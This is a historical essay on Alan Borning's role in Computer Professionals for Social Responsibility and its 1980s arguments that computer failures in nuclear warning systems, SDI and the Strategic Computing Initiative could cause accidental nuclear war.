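# Alan Borning and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

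## How CPSR began and what part Borning took, 1981 to 1983

Alan Borning is a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Washington in Seattle, where he taught from 1980 to 2016. In the early 1980s he was a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US non-profit through which programmers, engineers and researchers warned the public about the military use of computers. CPSR grew out of discussions in California in 1981 and dissolved in 2013. Borning sat on its board for four years, and he wrote and lectured on the danger that a computer failure could start a nuclear war. His best-known work on the subject, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery.

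Those discussions began at a tense moment in the Cold War. Ronald Reagan had won the presidency in November 1980, and many Americans feared that the United States and the Soviet Union were moving towards nuclear war. In 1979 and June 1980, the US early-warning system of satellites, radars and computers had produced false alerts of a Soviet missile attack.

The worry had a professional side for computer scientists because the Pentagon funded so much of their field. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of CPSR's first decade, describe military money as dominant in American computer science and electrical engineering throughout this period. Even in Silicon Valley, which already had a counter-cultural reputation, the missile maker Lockheed employed 24,000 people on a single campus in the 1980s, nearly twice as many as the chip maker Intel.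 Researchers who wanted to avoid defence contracts had few good places to go. CPSR started at one of them, Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto, where staff felt little pressure to apply for grants from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

### From a mailing list to an organization

The message that led to CPSR came from Severo Ornstein, a PARC engineer of about fifty who had spent much of his career on military-backed projects. In the 1950s, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, he had worked on SAGE, the Air Force's computer network for tracking aircraft. His job was to write the specification (a written statement of what a system should do in each situation) for how one sector of the country would hand an aircraft over to the next. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), he recalled thinking the assignment absurd because neither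 he nor his colleagues knew anything about the subject, but he wrote down what he thought should happen.

He later designed hardware for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, at the Boston-area firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. In 1976 he moved to PARC, partly because the work in Boston was becoming increasingly military. He had opposed the Vietnam War from the start.

Around the time Reagan came to power, Ornstein used PARC's internal email system to ask his colleagues whether they were as worried about nuclear war as he was. He told the Computer History Museum that this took some nerve, because people at PARC did not talk politics at work. Replies came almost at once. Some colleagues told him he had no business raising the subject in the office, and others answered that the country had to be strong. The people who shared his fear started talking to each other. Finn and DuPont date the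 resulting mailing list to 1981.

At first Ornstein did not want to found another organization, which he expected to bring overhead and wasted effort. He changed his mind because computing was so closely tied to the arms race, and because the public tended to think of computer people as wizards and might listen to them about nuclear weapons when it would not listen to a shoe salesman.

The PARC group was soon meeting regularly, joined by graduate students and researchers from Stanford University, people from other computer companies and local activists. Those attending included Terry Winograd, a Stanford professor known for an early program for understanding English. They discussed many subjects but kept returning to what computer professionals in particular could do for nuclear disarmament. At a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, the group settled on the name Computer Professionals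 for Social Responsibility. That October, Brian Cantwell Smith, a PARC researcher and CPSR's first president, was still sending his reports on the new organization to an address called "Antiwar.pa". Smith also circulated a general statement of CPSR's concerns, which members had argued over at length.

CPSR registered as a non-profit in early 1983, opened an office in Palo Alto and began to publish a newsletter. Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* (2019) likewise dates the start of organizing to 1981 and incorporation to 1983. Because of this gap, accounts differ on when CPSR began. Chapters followed quickly, first in cities where computer professionals already had strong ties to the Palo Alto group, and later across the country.

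### The physicians' model and its limits

CPSR's founders took as a model Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of American doctors dating from the 1960s, which had shown that members of a profession could publicly oppose nuclear war and still be seen as professionals. Doctors could speak with authority about what a bomb would do to a city's people and hospitals, and CPSR's members meant to speak in the same way about what computers could and could not do. In August 1982 several of them were debating by email what made the physicians effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends.

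They also copied the physicians' structure of local chapters, which suited them less well. Doctors live everywhere, but computer researchers in 1983 lived mostly around San Francisco and Boston, with a few clusters elsewhere. Ornstein later asked who was going to run a chapter in Montana or Idaho. He told the Computer History Museum that following the physicians so closely "may've been a mistake", though he thought the organization served its purpose for a while. When Finn and DuPont interviewed him in 2018, he similarly said that small chapters scattered unevenly over the country would not hold together.

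Palo Alto set the national agenda in the early years, but the chapters were free to follow their members' interests and did so. By the summer of 1983, only a few months after CPSR became a registered body, Peter Hubbard, a member in San Jose, was writing to the newsletter to complain of a drift away from "the nuclear issue" and to ask what the organization's real focus was. But the loose structure also let people who agreed about nuclear war and little else work together.

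Non-profit status shaped the work as much as the physicians did. The guidelines CPSR published when it registered made education its main task and ruled out introducing specific legislation or lobbying for it. The founders knew about these limits in advance; Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC and one of the founding members, wrote to colleagues about them in November 1982. A member could explain to a public meeting why a warning computer might fail, but could not campaign in CPSR's name for a bill to cut the computer's budget. This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the founders' authority came from their knowledge of computers, and teaching was the obvious way to use it. So early CPSR members read military planning documents, wrote up what they found, and took it to the press, to conferences and to other computer professionals.

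They could do so in reasonable safety because most had secure, well-paid jobs, and PARC's managers made no threats against the activism, though they did not support it. Finn and DuPont contrast this with the chip factories a few miles away, where many of the workers were immigrant women and companies fired union organizers. CPSR presented its work as a matter of professional conscience, which gave employers less reason to retaliate than a labour dispute would have. Still, the National Computer Conference refused CPSR a booth in 1983, and some members lost opportunities by speaking up in a field that depended on defence money.

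Similar groups existed before and alongside CPSR. Computer People for Peace organized computer workers nationally from 1968 to 1974, during the Vietnam War. Winograd had been a member, and the group influenced some others who later joined CPSR. In Boston, High Technology Professionals for Peace took a more practical approach, helping people find jobs outside the defence industry. Its members also worried about the computers that concerned CPSR. While active in the Boston group, Virginia Schaefer wrote about computer errors in the nuclear warning system in *'Launch On Warning'*, an article for the magazine *Science for the People*. The title refers to the policy of firing retaliatory missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded.

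CPSR was not alone in its alarm about false alerts. Unlike most anti-nuclear groups, it emphasized doubts about whether the computers would work, and its members spoke as people who built such systems.

### Borning's part

Borning earned a degree in mathematics from Reed College in Oregon in 1971, then a master's (1974) and a doctorate (1979) in computer science from Stanford. His dissertation described ThingLab, a system in which the user states constraints, or relations that must hold, and the program maintains them. For instance, the user can require a point to stay at the middle of a line, and the program keeps it there when something moves. He joined the University of Washington in Seattle in 1980, and constraint systems remained his main research for about the first half of his time there.

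Borning had already left Stanford for Seattle when Ornstein wrote to his colleagues, and as Ornstein remembered it, the mail system reached nobody outside PARC. There is therefore no good reason to think Borning took part in those first conversations.

He did have connections to the people who held them. Wikipedia's *Terry Winograd* lists him among Winograd's doctoral students, which, if right, connects him directly to one of the central figures in the Stanford half of the group. ThingLab is weaker evidence of a connection. The revived version runs on an emulator of Smalltalk-78, an early version of a programming language from PARC, so Borning was using PARC's software in the 1970s. That doesn't show whether he did the work at PARC, and his own short account of his career doesn't mention it.

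Borning's work on nuclear war seems to go back to a graduate seminar on computer reliability and nuclear war at the University of Washington in Seattle in autumn 1982. CPSR was still taking shape in Palo Alto at the time. It had chosen its name that summer and would register as a non-profit early the next year. The seminar was the kind of activity CPSR's founders had in mind, though it would go too far to call it a CPSR project.

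Borning writes in *Alan Borning*, the biography on his university web page, that he was "a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility" and served on the board of directors for four years. A University of Washington biography gives the same two facts in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent support.

The claim is still easy to believe. CPSR took about two years to form, and someone who joined from another city in 1982 or 1983 could fairly call himself a founder without having been at PARC in 1981. Finn and DuPont offer some outside backing as well. They recorded oral histories with seven people they call key figures of CPSR's early and middle years, and Borning is one of the seven, alongside Smith, Ornstein, Winograd and Suchman. He also lent them papers and clippings from his own files. (Finn works in the University of Washington's Information School, where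 Borning was an adjunct professor, so he was an easy person for her to find. That might account for the interview. It hardly accounts for his having kept the papers.)

Other people's descriptions of Borning vary. The author note for his chapter *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, in the book *Breakthrough*, credits his analysis of accidental nuclear war to his work with CPSR. The Tech Policy Lab's blurb for *My Politics as a Technologist*, a public conversation between Winograd and Borning at the University of Washington in November 2016, introduces Winograd as a founding member of CPSR and Borning as an expert in programming languages who had built tools for bus riders and voters. The blurb is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that people associated CPSR more with Winograd than with Borning.

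Borning gives no dates for his four years on the board. He places his CPSR work in the first half of his time at Washington, which would run to about 1998, and CPSR did not legally exist before 1983. He most likely served in the mid-1980s, because he was publishing on nuclear war then, but this is a guess based on his bibliography.

CPSR had a chapter in Seattle, and Borning, with his Stanford degree, was the kind of contact through whom the early chapters spread. But Finn and DuPont do not describe the Seattle chapter or name any local, regional or national office that he held.

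The people who ran CPSR in its first years were mostly in or near Palo Alto. Smith was president. Ornstein was chairman for several years, and he and his wife, Laura Gould, also a PARC researcher, did so much of the work that they gave up a plan to move to Europe after leaving PARC, because there was nobody else to keep the organization going. Suchman directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson and held several other posts through the decade. Winograd became national president in 1987. Borning, a founding member and director, ranked below this group and worked from another city. His name appears in none of the accounts of the presidency. The obvious place to look for the years he served is CPSR's board minutes, which are among the 96 boxes of its records at Stanford Libraries.

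## What CPSR argued about computers and weapons, 1982 to 1988

CPSR first set out its position in a general statement that Brian Cantwell Smith circulated in 1982. Members wrote that they were "particularly alarmed" by the growing part computers played in the nuclear danger. They deplored that their own skills were being used on weapons that added less to security than to "our common peril". Finn and DuPont note that earlier drafts were slightly more alarmist. The final text ran in CPSR's annual reports until the mid-1980s. An advertisement that CPSR wrote for the *San Jose Mercury News* made the narrower claim that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war".

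These complaints differ because someone can regret working on a weapon that functions perfectly, but the fear of an accident applies only to one that might fail. Lucy Suchman, who often led CPSR's internal discussions, asked which complaint the organization should take to the public. In Finn and DuPont's paraphrase, members could say that militarizing computers was wrong, or only that it would not work. Smith strongly favoured the technical case, especially where it taught people about the limits of computing.

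Suchman and John Larson explained in the first newsletter that members could discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare" at local meetings. In public, members would keep to the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

CPSR drew a moral conclusion from a technical argument. Computers fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and a failure in a nuclear crisis could kill millions of people before anyone corrected it, so it would be wrong to let computers make the decision. Only the first step required expertise in computing, which is why people with very different politics could accept the argument. Its drawback was that it relied on computers being unreliable, and most of CPSR's critics replied that engineers would make them reliable.

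### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, laid out a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on artificial intelligence (AI) and faster computers for the military. DARPA chose three applications to "pull" the research along. The Army would get a vehicle that could navigate and act without a driver. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to help aircrew overloaded with information. The Navy would get a system to help command a carrier battle group by forecasting events and weighing possible responses.

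DARPA's main reason was that war had become too unpredictable for rigid programs. In its example from a recent conflict, one side had a computerized radar for tracking aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent planes over the horizon in groups of four that split in four directions at once. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four planes. Programmers at home then took several days to write a fix and fly it out.

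DARPA concluded that the military needed more adaptable computers. In a 1984 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Severo Ornstein, Smith and Suchman instead took failures like this as a reason not to let computers make decisions that might have devastating consequences. They wrote that AI systems, like all others, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations".

Ornstein and his colleagues gave their reasons at more length in an assessment for *Communications of the ACM*, which *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted. They worried that DARPA's reasoning was circular, though they did not object to AI research or military projects as such. In their account, faster weapons pushed commanders to rely on computers, but computers could not cope with surprises, so commanders fell back on people. People could not keep up, so DARPA asked for better computers. Ornstein's group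 thought DARPA had overlooked the possibility that neither people nor computers could decide reliably at such speeds.

They objected to AI in particular because it lacked common sense. Someone giving a friend directions to the house doesn't mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do about them. Nobody can list all such knowledge in advance. DARPA had said that expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, could capture common sense. The three replied that the expert systems of the day had less of it than a small child. They pointed out that people with common sense had so far caught every false alert in the early-warning system, and had had time to do so.

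The critique had weaker support for its claim that DARPA meant computers to control strategic weapons. None of the three applications would have done so. The evidence was a passage in which DARPA said "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely in an extreme case, missile defence, but this was a prediction about a different programme. According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers had included even the three military applications mainly to satisfy generals and justify the spending to Congress.

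At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials conceded that shooting down Soviet missiles just after launch might require a decision by computer. Senator Joseph Biden asked the panel to suppose that the President made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake," said Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. Biden answered that he did not want Cooper running the programme. Ornstein and his CPSR colleagues quoted the exchange in full as proof that even officials close to the field expected too much of computers.

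It was an interruption at a heated hearing, and the Pentagon's prepared position was milder. Schwartz, a trade-press reporter, reported that officials told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. Outside advisers also backed the programme. In *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, a Defense Science Board task force led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg put battle management and autonomous vehicles among the uses of AI with the highest military payoff.

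Computer scientists were divided over SCI, even at PARC. The PARC researcher Mark Stefik reviewed it in *Strategic computing at DARPA* in July 1985. The journal's summary of his article calls the programme ambitious and perhaps over-scheduled, with some problems of definition, "but basically sound". Supporters like Stefik saw a chance to shape computer science research for generations, and Finn and DuPont remark that CPSR feared exactly that.

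### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The larger dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called "Star Wars", which Reagan had announced in March 1983. In 1984, estimates of its eventual cost ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion. CPSR's training packet for speakers described SDI as "an armed early warning system", since it would fire as soon as its sensors reported missiles, even if the report was false.

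CPSR's central objection was that nobody could test the software. The only realistic test was a full Soviet attack, and the attackers would try to do something the designers had not expected. CPSR told the public that no one could write trustworthy code that complex under those conditions.

In the summer of 1985 the argument gained a much better-placed advocate in David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada. He was one of nine scientists whom the SDI office had asked to advise on computing for battle management. The work paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on 28 June, enclosing eight short essays with a letter in which he recalled watching "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meetings.

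Parnas (1985) began *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In most older kinds of engineering, a small change in input makes a small change in output, so engineers can test some conditions and trust the ones in between. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a small change in input can change its output greatly. Programmers compensate by trying software in real use and repairing it. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and he knew of programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to make changes.

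Parnas argued that the designers of missile defence software would not know how enemy warheads and decoys behaved until the battle, or which of their own computers would survive its opening. They could not test the software under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a bug. Even if the software happened to work, he concluded, nobody could be confident beforehand that it would.

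Parnas was an ally of CPSR but did not share all its objections. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had never opposed defence work or defence funding. "My conclusions are not based on political or policy judgments," he wrote. This made him more useful to CPSR because nobody could attribute his view to pacifism. CPSR sold copies of his essays through its newsletter, and he wrote an article for it in 1986.

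Parnas's language later moved closer to CPSR's. *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview in *Peace Magazine*, presents him as having quit because he thought the public was being misled and wanted no part in it. An essay of his printed in 1988 is titled *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. Some computer scientists had combined the two kinds of objection from the start. A 1985 petition at Berkeley, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise".

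Some of SDI's defenders thought Parnas had given up too early. They said the panel's purpose was to explore problems and try to solve them (Los Angeles Times, *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). The panel, called the Eastport Study Group, gave a fuller answer that December in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It judged that the software could be built with technology that could be developed "within the next several years", but called battle management and communications the "paramount" problem of strategic defence.

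The Eastport panel accepted that software faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and proposed to design around them. Earlier planners had assumed a tightly coordinated system, but the panel wanted one whose parts depended less on each other, so that the programs would be simpler and engineers could judge the whole system by testing small pieces of it.

That reasoning works only if a fault or an attack that disables one part leaves the others alone. Parnas had said in his essays that systems degrade gracefully only when failures are rare and independent of each other, and that in a nuclear attack they would be neither. The two sides were also judging different systems. Parnas was judging the defence Reagan had promised, which would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The panel did not expect early versions to be near perfect, but thought them worth having if they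 made Soviet planners less certain of success. An imperfect defence might do that, but it would not meet Reagan's goal.

### John McCarthy's answer

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor who had helped to found AI research and the mathematical study of program correctness, wrote a more combative defence. In *Computing for SDI*, unpublished notes from late July 1985, he named "Parnas and CPSR" as people who said SDI's computing could not be debugged. He wrote that no law of computer science supported them and that deterrence did not require perfection.

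McCarthy (1985) turned the notes into a draft letter, leaving the addressee blank. In it he compared SDI with the software AT&T had used to switch the telephone network to electronic exchanges. He said the AT&T software had 50 million lines of code, versus 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI, and had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on. In the notes, three days earlier, he had described the AT&T program as only "about that long", meaning about 10 million. He argued that engineers could make SDI reliable in the same way, by proving parts of the program correct and simulating battles harsher than a real one. He accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" for the sake of a political cause. By the end of August he and Parnas were contributing to a discussion of SDI in Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an online digest.

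McCarthy had already written a short unpublished draft called *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), which is in his computer files from August of that year. It begins from the idea that computers offer many ways to improve society, and that professionals have a responsibility to find them and help bring them about. He complained that organizations mostly use computers to do their old work more cheaply, and that public bodies and universities are especially complacent. He proposed a new organization to promote better uses and suggested calling it "Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility". A version saved that December adds a few projects, such as databases that would expose people with bogus medical and legal degrees.

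Neither version mentions the existing CPSR, which had used the name for two years and had members at McCarthy's university. He may have meant the title as a jab. The files show no sign that he took the idea further, but the draft shows that "social responsibility" could just as easily mean building more.

### What a proof of correctness proves

Smith had dealt with both of McCarthy's remedies, proof and simulation, a month before McCarthy's letter, in a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The international physicians' movement held the symposium in Budapest, opening it on 28 June 1985, the day Parnas resigned.

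*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith 1985) opens with a false alert from October 1960. The early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack, but the officers who met to assess the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a mathematical proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the mistake.

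A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification. In Smith's example, the specification for a factoring program is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that the program meets this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. With the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 added, the next version could return −1 and −14 and still satisfy the specification. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

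The deeper problem is that both descriptions rest on the same model of the world, and any model has to leave things out. The designers at Thule left out the moon, so their program could have matched its specification perfectly and still reported an attack. Simulation has the same weakness, because programmers also build the simulated battle from a model. Only use in the real world tests the model, and Smith wrote that for Star Wars there would "never, God willing" be such a test.

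All this is also true of the software that helps to land aeroplanes, and Smith did not deny it. People trust such software because it has worked for a long time in the conditions it was made for, and because pilots and controllers can step in. He also granted that telephone companies could model their lines and connections impressively well. This partly answers McCarthy's comparison, because an enemy's battle plan lacks the regularity and familiarity of a telephone network.

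Smith's argument applied to people as well as machines. People also reason from partial models, he wrote, and a person with a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should make everyone as uneasy as a computer would. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons down, a political proposal he had reached through the kind of technical reasoning he recommended to CPSR.

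### Reaching the public

CPSR relied mainly on volunteers to bring these arguments to the public. It published a quarterly newsletter and trained members to give talks through its speakers' bureau, and its slide and audio show, *Reliability and Risk*, toured the country. Enthusiasm for the new personal computers made the job harder. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter recalled that *Time* had just put the computer on its "man of the year" cover. But in 1984 the trade magazine *Computing* called CPSR "the most interesting and fastest growing of all such organizations".

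CPSR member Jon Jacky, a colleague of Borning's at the University of Washington, published an article on SDI's software in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, the month Parnas resigned. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes it was the first piece in a popular magazine to explain the problem. That autumn, he reported for the CPSR newsletter on a debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists.

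The fullest collection of the arguments was *Computers in Battle* (1987), a 362-page book edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director. Ornstein wrote the opening chapter. Berlin and Eric Roberts, a later CPSR president, covered SDI, Jacky covered SCI, and Parnas wrote on the limits of confidence in weapons software. Other chapters covered the history of military computing, the defence economy and Pentagon funding of universities. Jacky, one of the contributors, admitted that the book was "quite partisan" but called it extremely thoroughly researched.

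Borning wrote the fourth chapter, "Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War", and used the same title for his journal article that year. Jacky singled out the chapter for its more than 140 references, which he said Borning and his colleagues had gathered over about five years. The work would therefore have started in about 1982, the year of the Seattle seminar.

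## Borning's case on computer failure and nuclear war, 1984 to 1988

Borning presented an early version of his argument to doctors before he published it for computer scientists. He spoke at the fourth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the organization that heard Smith's paper on correctness a year later. The organization printed Borning's early version in its *IPPNW Report* for October 1984.

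The magazine Computers and People (1985) ran a version in its January–February issue, with CPSR's name above that of Borning's university in the byline. In an accompanying editorial, the magazine's editor, Edmund Berkeley, calculated that if each of 10,000 steps has a 99.99 per cent chance of going right, the chance that they all go right is only about one in three.

The full article in *Communications of the ACM* (February 1987) has 20 pages and 142 references, and adds material on limited nuclear war, SDI and SCI. The chapter in *Computers in Battle* came out the same year. A much shorter version followed in *Breakthrough* (1988), a book by Soviet and Western contributors. Its editors called Borning's analysis "definitive". Because almost all his examples were American, Borning told the book's readers to expect similar failures in the Soviet Union or any other industrialized country.

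Borning's language became more careful. In 1985 he called launch-on-warning "foolhardy" and "simply not an acceptable policy". Neither phrase is in the 1987 article, where he argued at greater length that no country could responsibly adopt a policy that assumed its computers would never fail.

The acknowledgements in Borning's 1987 article are the best evidence of CPSR's part in the work. Borning traced some of the research to the 1982 seminar in Seattle and wrote that CPSR members had since "been generous with their help". He named sixteen people, including Ornstein, Gould, Chapman, Jacky and Parnas. The acknowledgements describe help with his own article, and nothing in them suggests that CPSR commissioned it.

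### The alert of 3 June 1980

Borning's main example was an incident that began at 1:26 a.m. near Omaha, at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, the air-defence headquarters inside a Colorado mountain, where staff saw no sign of an attack. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles on the way. Soon a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles too.

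SAC's duty controller sent about 100 B-52 crews to their bombers with orders to start the engines. Missile crews went on higher alert, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in Hawaii. Meanwhile, the senior duty officers at the three headquarters conferred. They doubted the attack was real because NORAD had no indication of it, the displays followed no logical pattern, and each command post was receiving different information. The alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

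Investigators traced the fault to one chip, which cost 46 cents according to *The New York Times*. The chip was in a computer that passed NORAD's findings to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, the computer constantly sent filler messages in the same form as a real attack report, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles detected. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero.

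The messages had none of the standard checks for corrupted data, such as a parity bit, which is an extra digit that lets the receiver detect a change in another digit. Borning therefore counted the incident as a design error as well as a hardware failure. The chip was bound to fail eventually, but the designers had chosen a test message that differed from a warning of nuclear war only in its numbers.

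Borning relied mainly on an unclassified Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, which differs from documents released later. In the Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter of three false warnings from the same device, the first lasting six seconds on 28 May. He wrote that the 3 June incident lasted about 30 minutes, though he may have been timing the false data rather than the alert.

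The accounts also differ on what happened next. In Borning's version, NORAD left the system as it was, hoping the fault would recur. It did on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that a program change made after 3 June to recognize a repeat did not immediately identify the error on 6 June. Brown's version would have supported Borning's argument better, because the change did not work as intended.

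Department of Defense officials were calmer about the bombers, and told Carter that crews often practised starting the engines and that "nothing irreversible was done".

An earlier false alert began on 9 November 1979, when someone fed a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer connected to the live warning system. Ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. The Pentagon responded sensibly by moving its testing to a separate computer, but this did not prevent the false alert caused by a failed chip seven months later.

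### Two arsenals as one system

Borning was struck by how far the effects of one chip had spread in June 1980. Soviet forces might have seen some of the American preparations and raised their own readiness, which would have given American commanders a real reason for alarm. The Pentagon reported no noticeable Soviet response. But Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross said "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked him about the danger of escalating alerts.

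Borning concluded that the two countries' weapons and warning systems should be treated as a single system. In calm times, it had enough human checks to withstand one error, or perhaps a few. In a crisis, officers would be less willing to blame a warning on the computer, and each side would react faster to the other. A Daily Kos writer later used this point, from Borning's chapter in *Computers in Battle*, in a post on the risks of war with Iran.

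His historical example came from Paul Bracken's book on nuclear command. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports:

- Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey.
- A hundred Soviet MiG fighters were over Syria.
- A British bomber had been shot down there.
- A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles.

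General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that these reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear strike. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the MiGs were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. No computer had failed. Borning worried that the faster, more complex networks of the 1980s could similarly link unrelated events into a pattern, leaving people less time to recognize the mistake.

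### Launch-on-warning

Launch-on-warning would take away most of the time needed for the human checks that worked in 1980. A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and American radars could detect it only about halfway through the flight. The Pershing II missiles that NATO was placing in Western Europe could hit Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less.

Borning acknowledged that launching on warning had a military logic. The newest missiles were accurate enough to threaten even hardened silos, and a country that launched on warning could fire its missiles before the enemy's warheads hit the silos. Planners might also activate the policy only during a crisis, to limit the danger in ordinary times. But Borning took this as an admission that they did not fully trust the warning system, even though they would be relying on it when they most needed caution.

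Richard Garwin, a physicist and well-known defence consultant, had made a detailed case for the capability in *International Security* in 1979. He proposed that the United States enable it only if its missile submarines became vulnerable. Several infrared satellites would detect an attack, and the country's leaders would decide only whether a massive attack was under way. About 50 Minuteman missiles would then launch unarmed, and a coded command would arm them in flight. If the warning proved false, the United States would still have most of its missiles and might have killed nobody.

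Garwin also estimated the chance that stray signals would fire the missiles. With a 20-digit code, a random signal has one chance in 10²⁰ of matching. He expected lightning and electrical noise to produce less than one plausible signal a year. Even at 1,000 a minute, or about 5 × 10⁸ a year, the annual chance of a match would be about 5 × 10⁻¹². Garwin estimated that this risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

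Borning agreed that the calculation was "correct in a narrow sense" but called it "most misleading", because it left out everything else that could go wrong. Existing American procedure required two kinds of sensor to agree, normally satellites and radar, but Garwin would have relied on satellites alone. Soviet commanders would also see 50 missiles coming and might retaliate, since they could not know the warheads were unarmed.

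Garwin wanted the missiles to fly unarmed partly because sensors could give false readings, but he gave no probability for such readings. His figure covered only the part of the problem that cryptography handles well.

Garwin's later remarks make the objection about the 50 missiles harder to dismiss. In *Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), from War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, he said that if the Soviets had struck first, they would fire their remaining weapons as soon as American missiles took off. He was describing a war already under way, but in a severe crisis an American launch on a false alarm could look much the same to the Soviets.

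Officials would not say that the United States had adopted launch-on-warning, but Borning found strong evidence that it was an option. General Ellis of SAC had told Congress that the option was useful because the enemy could not be sure whether the United States would use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, went further and testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning".

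Records published by the National Security Archive (2019) support Borning on this. In autumn 1979 William Odom, a White House security aide, objected to a launch-under-attack option that had recently entered the nuclear war plan, because he did not think the warning systems were good enough. President Reagan later kept the option as a way to leave Moscow "uncertain", much as Ellis had argued. The Archive's dating conflicts with the claim, in a book Borning cited, that the option had always been in the plan.

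People worried about false alarms before CPSR existed. Schaefer had quoted Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who wrote in 1969 that launch-on-warning was "technically viable" but feared the consequences of a false alarm. Schaefer thought critics focused too much on technical failure and too little on the political forces behind the policy.

Clifford Johnson, apparently the "Cliff Johnson" whom Borning thanks, challenged the capability in court. He argued that it usurped Congress's power to declare war and that it handed the president's authority to subordinates, because a president would have no time to decide. A federal court dismissed his suit in July 1984, and his lawyer argued the appeal, *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985), in the Ninth Circuit a year later. Borning's 1987 article describes a Johnson case as still current, but no court struck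 the capability down.

### Why better engineering was not enough

Borning agreed that engineers could build better warning systems, which was the obvious reply to his argument. In 1980 NORAD was using computers designed in the mid-1960s. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 per cent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command network succeeded. Borning also retold a story about the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations, who picked up a special telephone to the Pentagon to show it to a visitor, and nothing happened. The general explained that he hadn't known he had to dial 0 to get the operator.

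But safeguards also add complexity. Borning's example was the first space shuttle, which carried four main computers running the same software and a fifth running different software as a backup. When programmers fixed a timing error, they created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on. This new fault, which arose from the redundancy itself, delayed the launch at the last minute. Borning cited an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of software fixes introduce a new error.

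Borning considered errors in the specification the worst kind, because the specification is where designers have to anticipate the outside world. *Gemini V* splashed down 100 miles from its target because a programmer had left out the earth's motion around the sun. The moonrise alert of 1960, which the system reported with 99.9 per cent certainty, resulted from another such error. Borning followed Smith in arguing that a proof of correctness would not have caught it.

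Program verification was mostly a research subject when Borning wrote, and it has advanced a great deal since. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covering about 8,700 lines of code. Such proofs can rule out whole classes of programming error, but they don't check the specification, so this part of Borning's argument still holds.

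Like Smith, Borning thought simulation was no substitute for long use in real conditions. Routine operation would soon expose a problem like the false alarm caused by the moon, but nuclear command systems also had to work while both superpowers were on high alert, and nobody could safely test that. As far as the public record showed, both had never been on high alert at the same time. NORAD had never even called a Missile Attack Conference, the top level of its alert procedure, which would involve the president.

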